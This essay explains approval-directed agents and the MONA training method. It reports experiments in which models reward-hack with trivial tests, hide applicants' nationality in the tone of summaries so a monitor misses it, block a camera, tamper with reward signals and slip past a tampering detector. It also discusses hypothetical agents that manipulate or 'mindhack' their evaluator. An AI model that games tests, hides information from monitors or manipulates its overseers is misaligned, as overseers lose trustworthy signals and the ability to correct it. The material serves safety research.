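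The experiments give some support to both Turner's and Shah's positions. A few hundred drafts from a small model were enough to expose errors in an unaided reward model, as Turner would expect. A correction that takes little compute then removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which is consistent with Shah's position. But Turner's claim is about agents that deliberately look for errors, and independent drafts are a much weaker test of the evaluator than such agents would be.

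Turner instead proposes building agents that do not search for the highest-rated option. People rarely search this way. Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may reject the best one, but the mistake is small because nobody designed the projects to exploit that mood. Turner hopes for agents that similarly think of a few plans and choose a good one.

Shah objects that an agent can be unsafe even if it considers only two or three plans, because those plans are not random and their safety depends on how the agent came up with them. An assistant that drafts two recommendations might have learned to write accurate ones or ones that win over managers. The number of drafts is the same, but in the second case most of the selection took place in training.

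Turner agrees that the source of the plans matters, and thinks this favours agents that value the goal itself over agents that value an evaluator's rating. The running example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. If training taught it to care about diamonds, it will tend to propose plans about diamonds, and a plan that fools its own judgment would be an accident. If it learned to care about how an evaluator rates its diamond-making, it will tend to propose plans such as studying how the evaluator works.

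Shah accepts that different training produces different plans, but replies that Turner then has to explain how that training would go. Developers might mistakenly reward a plan that yields pictures of diamonds and end up with an AI that pursues pictures. In Turner's parable of the mother, the child who is meant to value hard work might come to value challenges instead, enrol in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Shah is unsure whether a good enough evaluator or the right values would be easier to achieve.

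Shah's point about where the plans come from applies to the assistant no matter which of them is right about that. The number of options an agent visibly considers is a lower limit on how hard it has searched.

### Approving the steps of the search

Christiano's idea of letting Hugh's approval govern Arthur's internal steps is one way to control where the plans come from. Arthur would then run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, not because it would help him find an action Hugh would rate highly.

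In the office, the assistant might prepare its recommendation by looking up last year's invoices, comparing prices per parcel, and testing which wording makes the manager overlook a cancellation fee. If the manager rates only the finished recommendation, they may reward the wording that the test selected, whereas if they rated each step, they would recognize the test's purpose and reject it.

Many approved steps can still add up to very strong selection, just as 20 mild daily choices add up to 28 nats. But none of that selection aims at the final rating. To mislead the manager about the fee, the assistant would need a series of steps that each look acceptable and together happen to produce the misleading wording.

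A reader objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's rating errors down a level. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the actions. He planned to achieve this through iterated amplification, in which the evaluator gets help from earlier versions of the agent, so that both become more capable together. He also conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh badly misrates, even when the process behind them is dumb. So internal approval does not remove the need to limit the search.

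There is also the practical question of what counts as an internal step. Christiano gives the example of a small function he wrote to decide which of two methods a program should use next. He could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. A system made of many such parts would be approval-directed at nearly every level.

Developers train today's language models end to end as one large network, not as separate parts like these, and the network's internal steps have no labels that a manager could rate. In 2014, Christiano thought that a search that treats agents as black boxes, selecting them only by their behaviour, probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later withdrew that conclusion, and said that his main priority was either to make the idea work for systems trained this way or to understand exactly what prevents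 this. Turner doubts that an evaluator will always be able to inspect the thoughts behind a plan. If the manager can't inspect them, the manager can again rate only the finished recommendation.

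## Training each step on its own approval

An agent whose messages are rated separately can still learn to plan across them. If developers train the assistant to maximize the month's total of daily ratings, a message on Monday gets credit for all the ratings that follow it. Suppose the assistant offers on Monday to prepare the cost sheet that the manager will use on Friday to check its recommendation. Training on the total will favour cost sheets that make Friday's recommendation look good. If Monday's message gets credit only for Monday's rating, slanting the cost sheet gains the assistant nothing, unless the slant itself impresses the manager on Monday.

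The second half of the argument for rating single actions concerns incentives rather than the number of options. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a training method in *MONA* and tested it at Google DeepMind. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Turner about how robust an evaluator needs to be.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step of a task earns a reward, such as a person's rating or the share of tests that a program passes. In a task with T steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action at step i that maximizes

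r_i + E[r_(i+1) + … + r_T],

which is the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps. Developers often shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, called the discount. Myopic optimization keeps only r_i, as if the discount were zero.

An agent trained this way has no reason to lay groundwork. It would never collect last year's invoices, for instance, because collecting them earns nothing until someone uses them. MONA therefore adds an approval term, and the agent maximizes

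r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the evaluator's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The manager can approve of collecting invoices because the manager knows what they are for. The agent can still learn long plans this way, but the foresight comes from the evaluator. It does not come from trying many sequences of actions and reinforcing the ones that end in a high score.

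Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high total reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to. For example, producing a slanted cost sheet and then a recommendation that relies on it is a multi-step hack, while putting an invented figure in a recommendation is a single-step hack, however long the recommendation is.

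MONA targets only multi-step exploitation of the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much harder to detect than single-step exploitation, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones and because training can produce sequences of actions that lead to situations no person has seen before.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper states the claim about incentives precisely. The setup can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from each action to the situation it produces, from each situation to the next, and from each situation to its reward. The agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximizes. Under ordinary training, Monday's message affects Tuesday's situation, which affects Wednesday's, and so on to Friday's rating. Because Friday's rating counts, the agent has an incentive to control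 everything in between. Under MONA, only the present reward and the present approval count, and no arrow runs back to them from later situations. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the situation its action immediately produces, the present reward and the present approval, but nothing later.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent can still gain by making the evaluator believe an action will turn out well when it won't. An assistant trained with MONA has no reason to prepare a misleading cost sheet on Monday to benefit on Friday, but it has as much reason as ever to oversell the sheet on Monday.

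The theorem also describes only the agent's incentives, so a myopic agent can still carry out a hack by accident. It can take the first step because that step earns a good rating of its own, then take the second because the opportunity is there. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. They think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than ones that training searches for, since few strategies would by chance both look good and be harmful.

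### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, each of which they designed to contain a multi-step hack. In each of the two settings that used a language model, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems. It first wrote ten test cases, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would start with room to improve.

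After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on separate tests that neither model had written. The result held across ten runs of each method. Nobody had to notice or penalize the trivial tests, because the MONA model gained nothing in the first step by writing them.

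In the second setting, which was about hiding information, the model summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor, which was another copy of the model, penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

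The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model under ordinary training scored higher, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either model's summaries. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, keeping even the "correct" answer the same. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her very low debt-to-income ratio when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was listed as English.

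This is good evidence that ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information from one step to the next, but weaker evidence that the monitor taught it to hide that information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

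They also had an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the tone alone could sway an ordinary reader. By the end, the copy earned only about half as much as the trained model, which had learned to read the hints in its own summaries. MONA is supposed to prevent this kind of coordination between steps.

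Developers will probably want to train against monitors. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar predicts that companies will struggle to release agents that a monitor keeps reporting for misbehavior. MONA lets them penalize a step for what the monitor finds in it without also rewarding that step for the final result.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn two points.

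Here the researchers varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps ahead whose rewards count. With a horizon of one, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera, but it became more likely to do so as the horizon grew. To produce the approvals, the researchers calculated how well an agent that did the job properly would fare from each position, then added random errors. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but at some horizon it still did the job without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

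To test whether MONA works only because a short-sighted agent never discovers the exploit, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped it from doing so and taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch.

### Approval that depends on results

The evaluator might give better approvals after seeing what happened. For example, the manager could wait until Friday, see how the week went, and then rate Monday's message. In a 2020 exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Shah proposed a similar method in which the evaluator would watch the whole sequence of actions and then rate each one individually. Ngo objected that this would bring the problem back, because if a series of actions leads the evaluator to overrate the result, the evaluator will rate every action in it highly.

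An experiment in *MONA* supports Ngo's objection. In the loan setting, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, because the copy never changed. Instead, it learned to sway the copy by giving the summary a positive or negative tone according to nationality. Swapping the nationalities showed that the decisions again depended on them.

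Farquhar and colleagues therefore order ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the evaluator asks whether the action would help the evaluator finish the task alone. In the next, the evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this in most cases and used it for their main experiments. An evaluator could also ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high score, and lead the evaluator to approve a hack that the evaluator doesn't understand. Letting someone play out the rest of the task in a simulator is riskier still. If the evaluator plays it out in the real world and passes the final reward back to each step, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

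Rating one action at a time protects the evaluator from exploitation only if the evaluator judges the action itself, not its results. A manager who rates each message by whether costs fell that month is still rating outcomes.

In Camera Dropbox, the approvals came from a calculation that already contained the right answer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with a learned evaluator. Heath began with the results that the MONA researchers had released for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% after MONA. Heath did not run the training again, so these figures confirm what the original runs produced but do not independently replicate it.

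Heath then trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended run, the other that it belonged to a hacking run, and the approval was the difference between the two. The best agent trained on these approvals never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat at it. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a learned evaluator is enough for MONA. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

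### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that a single action can complete. In the programming setting, the model could write code in the second step that recognizes each test case and returns the expected answer. This earns a full score immediately, so a myopic agent still has an incentive to do it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would not stop chatbots from flattering users by agreeing with them either, since each flattering reply earns its own rating.

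*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows reward hacking within a single step, although it does not study myopia. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Each problem had one prompt, one answer and one reward, so ordinary and myopic training would be identical. The score that the loophole inflated reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 training steps. The model's true score, measured on versions without the loophole, peaked at about 0.5, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and was zero after two. Restricting the updates to directions that the model's weights had moved in during a short period of clean training kept the true score above 0.5 after two passes.

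Farquhar and colleagues tested language models on tasks of only two steps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied longer tasks by turning small grid games into text. In one game, a boat earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. They earned about 22 points on the visible score and close to zero on a hidden score for real progress, on which completing laps would have earned about 50.

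Çağatan and Zhao also tried a training method that credits individual steps more precisely, in two other games, and the models learned the same bad strategies. That method is not myopic, because it still rewards steps for leading to a high score. In MONA's experiments, agents under ordinary training also received separate rewards for separate steps and still hacked them. Separate ratings help only when later ratings don't count towards earlier actions.

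An evaluator who approved or disapproved of each move would probably have stopped the boat. Shah argued in 2020 that a person watching a similar boat-racing game, in which an agent drove in circles to collect points, would not have approved of those moves. These experiments did not test per-move approval with a language model in either game, so this remains a plausible prediction.

### Planning that the training did not reward

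Ngo argues more broadly that training an agent on immediate ratings does not make it think only about the present. If the manager rates each message by how much it will help over the coming month, the assistant will get the best ratings by working out what will help over that period. It may then learn to plan, and the training does not determine what it will use that ability for.

Ngo supported this with a mathematical equivalence. For any set of ratings, there is a reward function under which ordinary, far-sighted training favours the same actions. This function rewards each action with its rating minus the highest rating available at the next step. Suppose one of Monday's actions is rated 7, and the best action it leaves available on Tuesday, the last day, is rated 9. The assistant receives 7 − 9 = −2 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, a total of 7, which is the Monday action's own rating. A far-sighted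 assistant therefore ranks Monday's actions by their ratings. Ngo concluded that if the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour, they may also produce the same kind of thinking. He acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with the training.

Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but defended the training on other grounds. A small mistake in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophe the best option, because an agent with almost any simple goal has reason to gain resources and avoid interference. A small mistake in rating actions rarely does so, because the evaluator would also have to approve of the steps that lead to the catastrophe. The conversion between ratings and rewards doesn't affect this argument, because people who design rewards for outcomes don't build them from careful ratings of actions. A reward function built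 that way would be about as safe as the ratings.

Some planning may also come from other parts of a model's training. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs although they learn by predicting one word fragment at a time. They also warn that a model whose developers have given it a character may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. For example, an assistant might pick up a preference for one delivery firm from its pretraining text, then promote that firm over several weeks of individually unremarkable messages. MONA would not reinforce the scheme as a whole, but it would not discourage it either, as long as the manager approved of each message.

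### Approved steps that add up badly

When the manager rates each message separately, nobody rates the month's work as a whole. The manager avoids errors in judging whole plans but also loses the chance to see a bad plan in full and reject it.

Suppose the assistant proposes a small saving every working day, and each one makes deliveries 2% less reliable. The manager considers each trade reasonable. After 20 days, reliability is down to 0.98^20, or about 67% of its original level, and the manager would have refused the combined trade if the assistant had offered it on the first day. Each rating was correct by the manager's standard, which was to compare each proposal with the day before, and no step was a hack.

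Heath gives examples from other fields. A medical system might order tests that are each defensible but together serve mainly to improve its measured performance. A security system might relax its alert settings a little at a time, with a good reason each time, until it misses new kinds of attack. Heath suggests that short horizons and expert approval could restrain such systems. They would remove the reward for steering towards a bad cumulative result, but small changes could still add up to one if the approver looks only at the latest change. An evaluator who compares each proposal with the original position is more likely to notice, and the approval in MONA can include that comparison because it is supposed to take the future into account.

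The probability of a harmful series depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are related. In the 2020 discussion, Turner doubted that rating actions would produce power-seeking agents, because many nearly independent judgements would all have to favour one dangerous course. If a scheme needs ten harmful steps and the manager has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each, the chance that all ten pass is 1 in 10^20. Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent, because the evaluator asks of every action whether it will lead to the desired result. A manager who wrongly believes that a certain firm is reliable may, because of that one mistake, approve all ten steps towards depending on it.

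### Good strategies that look bad

An evaluator who must approve each step in advance will also reject good steps they don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. The reward in Go is exactly right, so a surprising move that wins is good, but when the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and people can't always tell which.

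An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly states how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert from every starting point. This is because the agent picks the best action at each step, given that the expert would take over afterwards, while the expert may pick a worse one. If the approvals instead correctly reflect the best possible continuation, the agent behaves optimally. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how far ahead the evaluator can see. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to save MONA for more capable systems whose hacks people could no longer expect to notice.

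Ngo considered the drawback very serious. It is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it, and he thought having to supervise each of AlphaGo's moves would have delayed it by years or decades. Shah's answer, like Christiano's, was to keep the evaluator more capable than the agent through methods such as iterated amplification.

Ngo thought that a far-sighted evaluator would also be easier to manipulate. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph well, the evaluator has to predict the rest, and a detailed enough prediction would include the propaganda, which might sway the evaluator. An evaluator who predicts less is safe from the propaganda but can't supervise work in which the details matter, such as building a rocket. Ngo thought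 that engineering probably depends on finer details than persuasion does, though the reverse is possible. The argument applies mainly to evaluators who imagine later text word for word. A manager can often judge that a cost sheet will be useful on Friday without imagining Friday's message.

### Tampering with the present rating

MONA leaves in place the incentive to influence the present rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar, Ngo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) had already reported an experiment on this incentive, with agents that can physically alter the signal they learn from. Suppose one of the assistant's ten buttons also adds 5 points to whatever rating the manager enters next. The manager gives that button 2 out of 10 and the best honest button 6. If the manager always rates the button the assistant has just pressed, the bad button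 scores 7 and training reinforces it, even though only the immediate rating counts.

*Decoupled approval* breaks this link. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the evaluator to rate the other, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely. When the assistant presses the bad button, the 5 extra points go to whichever button it asked about. If it presses the bad button a tenth of the time, every button's average rating rises by half a point, and the best honest button stays ahead. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update is the same as it would be without tampering, provided tampering adds the same amount to every rating the agent could have asked for.

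They tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the agent's rewards or ratings as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. The approvals came from a network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, so the experiment tested tampering rather than errors of judgement. The researchers trained the approval-based agents with two standard learning algorithms.

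| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

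The last row is the benchmark, since an agent with nothing to gain still knocked into the blocks in 6% of episodes. Myopic approval alone removed most of the tampering. These agents threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. This is what we would expect from Theorem 3.1, as the agents took opportunities within a step but did not create them for later steps. Adding decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

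Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with ordinary rewards and a penalty from a tampering detector, and they ended the episode early whenever the detector was confident of tampering. The agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector.

They caution that how well myopic approval works probably depends on how much a single action can do. The proof also holds only if the tampering affects all ratings equally, as it does with the faulty button. But a recommendation whose wording misleads the manager raises only its own rating. Asking the manager about a separately drawn message doesn't help, because the manager has to read a misleading message to rate it.

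## Actions that influence the evaluator, and why text differs

Unlike a faulty button that adds points to the rating the assistant receives, a persuasive message changes the person who gives the rating. In 2014, a reader raised this problem with Christiano in the comments on his essay about approval-directed agents.

### The question about a one-step agent

The exchange was about a version of Arthur that learns Hugh's standards from examples. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including a past action or one that Arthur never took. Arthur learns to predict these entries and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In Arbital's copy of the essay, Christiano writes that a clever enough Arthur would realize that an action's rating is whatever Hugh enters later, but would still make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgments.

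The reader doubted this because Arthur seemed a lot like a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes its total expected reward, that cares only about its next reward. Such an agent might learn that taking over the terminal where Hugh types his ratings leads to a top rating. Christiano replied that a one-step horizon makes an agent much less worrying, because it will try to take over only if it can succeed in a single step. The reader answered that what counts as a single step depends on how the agent models the world. One action could cut Hugh's connection to the terminal, take as long as needed to gain control, and then give the agent a top rating.

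The reader next imagined an argument that would "mindhack" Hugh, so that he adopted alien values and gave Arthur high ratings. Arthur could present it in one step, without a break-in, and the reader expected Arthur to present it for the same reason that a one-step AIXI would.

### NULL and HACK

Christiano answered with a choice between two actions. NULL does nothing, and HACK hacks Hugh. Hugh can rate each action either as he is now or after the hack, which makes four ratings. Christiano gave no figures, so those below are illustrative.

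| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximizes its next reward compares what it would receive after each action. If it does nothing, Hugh stays as he is and gives NULL a reward of 0.8. If it hacks him, the hacked Hugh gives HACK a reward of 1.0, so the agent hacks him.

Arthur compares the two actions differently. He predicts how likely Hugh is to be hacked, and uses that same prediction to estimate the rating of each action. If p is the probability that he will hack Hugh, the expected ratings are

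NULL: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p

HACK: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p.

HACK comes out ahead only if p is greater than 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44. At p = 0.1, Arthur expects 0.73 for NULL and 0.19 for HACK, so he does nothing. At p = 0.6, he expects 0.38 and 0.64, so he hacks. (The formula in Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities, but his explanation fits only this version.)

The difficulty is that p is Arthur's prediction about himself, and he does whatever he predicts, whether that is leaving Hugh alone or hacking him. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to settle it. He thought the main remaining danger came from outsiders. Someone who displaced Hugh could approve of the actions that let them displace him, and Arthur might take those actions as soon as he expected that approval.

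In another of Christiano's examples, action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would now give Y 0.6 and X 0.5, an agent that maximizes its next reward takes X, because that raises X's rating to 0.7. Arthur takes Y whatever he believes about p, because the expected increase is the same for both actions. Uesato and colleagues' proof for decoupled approval also needs equal increases, but HACK raises its own rating by 0.9 and lowers the rating of NULL by 0.7.

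Christiano thought two other protections mattered more than this difference between Arthur and a one-step AIXI. The first is to give Arthur so few actions that a one-step attack is unlikely to be among them. The second is to define approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if it did not happen, called a *counterfactual rating*. Only the top row of the table then matters, so Arthur compares 0.8 with 0.1 and does nothing, whatever he expects himself to do. An agent that writes 200-word messages has about 10^361 options, so it mostly loses the first protection and its safety depends heavily on the second.

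### Rating an action that does not happen

Counterfactual rating suits physical actions. To explain decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues describe a simpler procedure that would be impractical at scale. The agent sends the evaluator a text description of a proposed action, the evaluator rates it, and only then does the agent act. An action that would corrupt the ratings can't corrupt its own, because the evaluator has already given it. If the assistant proposes to press a button that adds 5 points to the next rating, the manager can give that proposal 2 out of 10, and the rating stays at 2 because reading about the button doesn't add any points.

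The procedure works only if the description is harmless, and in this version the agent writes the description. The same issue arises in Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the evaluator rates it. They say this leaves the reasoning behind their method intact but can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An assistant with ten buttons has only ten actions, but if it can also argue for its choice, the manager is rating the argument as well as the button.

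In 2018, just after the essay reappeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, another reader described a case in which the problem came entirely from the description of the action. The reader imagined having unlimited computing power and a perfect scan of Hugh. For every possible action, a simulated copy of Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves, and the agent takes the action with the highest setting. The reader said that this process would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving.

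Christiano's first of two replies was that the agent finds such a sequence only if it searches over sequences and Hugh rates each one as a whole. If it searches over individual actions, it finds only ones that lead Hugh to approve. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the debate, IssaRice points out that this reply seems to depend on what counts as a single action, since Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as one.

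The second reply was that the sequence would harm Hugh when someone described it to him, not when the agent carried it out. Suppose the agent can press thousands of buttons, and the list of presses spells out a hypnotic text. The simulated Hugh reads the list and turns his dial to the maximum. The agent then presses the buttons, which might order some odd office supplies. This wastes the agent's time, but the real Hugh never reads the text and is unaffected.

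This reply no longer helps if the action is a message to Hugh, because sending the message shows the real Hugh the same words that brainwashed the copy.

### Why rating a message means reading it

Suppose that HACK is a 200-word recommendation to the manager. The table still has four ratings, but nobody can collect all of them. Counterfactual rating requires the 0.1 in the top row, which is the manager's opinion of the message before it has had any effect. But the manager has to read the message to rate it, and by the end it has had its effect, so the manager gives it the 1.0 in the bottom row. If the manager rated NULL beforehand, the comparison is between 0.8 and 1.0, exactly as for the agent that maximizes its next reward. If the manager read HACK first, NULL gets only 0.1, so one manipulative message can also distort the ratings of later messages.

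Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it specifically raises its own rating. They suspect that a weaker guarantee than the one they prove might hold if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at any step, but they leave that for later work.

A guarantee of this kind would help more against rare, spectacular attacks than against common manipulation such as ordinary salesmanship. If one message in a billion can mindhack the manager, a million training messages have about a 0.1% chance of including one, so training will probably never reinforce it. But if one draft in twenty exaggerates a saving, a million messages will include about 50,000 exaggerations, and training will reinforce them whenever they raise the rating.

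A good message is supposed to change the manager's mind, so counting only what the manager thought before reading it would not help. For example, a recommendation might mention a cancellation fee that the manager had forgotten, which should change the manager's opinion of renewing the contract. When the manager rates a button from a description, leaving it unpressed loses nothing, because its effects on the rating system provide no useful information. In a message, however, the same words carry both the useful information and the manipulation.

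One response is to have the evaluator rate the plan behind the message instead of the message. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), building on a 2018 post by Abram Demski. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, a fuller name for Christiano's iterated amplification.) If the human judges each plan before it is carried out, "brainwash the human" gets a low score, because the human has not yet been brainwashed.

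Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. His example is Alex, who is proud of being honest and admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But while making the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to him even though it would impress the real Hugh later. Byrnes adds that other motives can outweigh this one, and that he has no plan for building an AI that works like Alex.

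For the office assistant, this would mean showing the manager the plan "word the message so that the manager overlooks the fee". The manager could reject that without seeing the wording. But the plan has to be described honestly, and an assistant trying to win approval has no reason to do that. Byrnes also points out that an actual human could not judge all the plans. An AI would form them in terms of its own model of the world, which people can't read, and there would be too many. Even one person considers several plans a second in daily life, or millions a year. A learned substitute for the human would have to judge most of the plans, and its judgments may differ from the human's.

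### Three kinds of reader

The evaluator, a later user and a predictive model of the evaluator may all read the same message, and it can cause a different problem with each.

The evaluator reads the message to rate it. If the message misleads the evaluator, the error directly affects the choice of message or the training signal. The evaluator may also keep believing what it was told, as when a manager accepts a false claim about savings and then rates other firms against it.

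The later user reads the message because the system sent it. In Christiano's defence of maximization on Arbital, the operator reviews only a small fraction of actions, so most messages would reach users without any rating. An assistant that learned from other managers' ratings would send this manager the sort of recommendation that persuaded those managers. If people have similar weaknesses, its tricks will work on this manager too, although nothing in training referred to this manager.

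An agent trained only on an evaluator's immediate rating has no separate reason to influence users unless they supply the ratings. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings. MONA would remove the incentive to do this gradually over many conversations, but not the incentive to do it within a single turn of dialogue, which Farquhar and colleagues give as an example of a natural step.

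The predictive model may be a reward model or Arthur's internal estimate of what Hugh would say. It can overrate a message that would persuade nobody. For example, the blackboard scribbles in Turner's parable get a high rating from the child's model of his mother, but nothing suggests that they would impress his real mother. If the assistant sent the manager such gibberish, the manager would notice immediately. A slight tendency to overrate long or confident recommendations would be harder to notice.

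An accurate model of Hugh has a different weakness. If a text would mislead the real Hugh, a perfect model of him gives it a high rating, and the agent sends it. Improving the model therefore removes the gibberish but not the text that would persuade Hugh by misleading him. Christiano worried that very long reflection could alter the hypothetical Hugh's priorities, and preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. But conditions would not be normal if Hugh spent those hours studying a text that an agent selected for its effect on him.

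A model has one practical advantage over a person as an evaluator. The system can use a fresh copy for every message, so a manipulative message can't affect the ratings of the others. In the NULL and HACK example, this keeps NULL's rating at 0.8, but HACK still gets 1.0.

### Summaries, separate readers and delayed ratings

The manager could rate a summary of the recommendation instead of the recommendation itself. If something other than the assistant wrote the summary, this would remove persuasive wording and emotional appeals, but the summary could easily include a false claim. For example, if the recommendation presents a one-off rebate as a yearly saving and the summarizer believes it, the summary will repeat the claim in neutral language. If the assistant writes the summary, the manager is rating a shorter text by the same author. In MONA's loan experiment, a model's summaries conveyed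 an applicant's nationality through their tone alone.

A separate reader could rate the recommendation before the manager sees it, so the manager would rate nothing and could read each recommendation with a clear head. However, a recommendation that fools the first reader still goes to the manager, so the first reader has to be harder to fool, perhaps by knowing the delivery business or having last year's invoices. More readers help if they make different mistakes. If a misleading recommendation fools 30% of readers and needs approval from three of them, it has a 2.7% chance of getting through. But an assistant that picks the best-rated of many recommendations will tend to find the ones that fool nearly everybody, and a third reader adds little protection against those.

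Delaying the rating lets the manager see some results. A manager who liked a flattering recommendation on Monday might rate it lower after seeing what the contract cost by June. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce flattery by showing evaluators the simulated outcome of an AI's reply before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but think it is safer to keep rating future superhuman systems in advance and to deal with flattery by other means. A real delay has the further problem that the manager has already read the message and may judge the results in light of it. For example, if the AI wrote that costs always rise in the spring, the manager might excuse an increase that the new firm caused.

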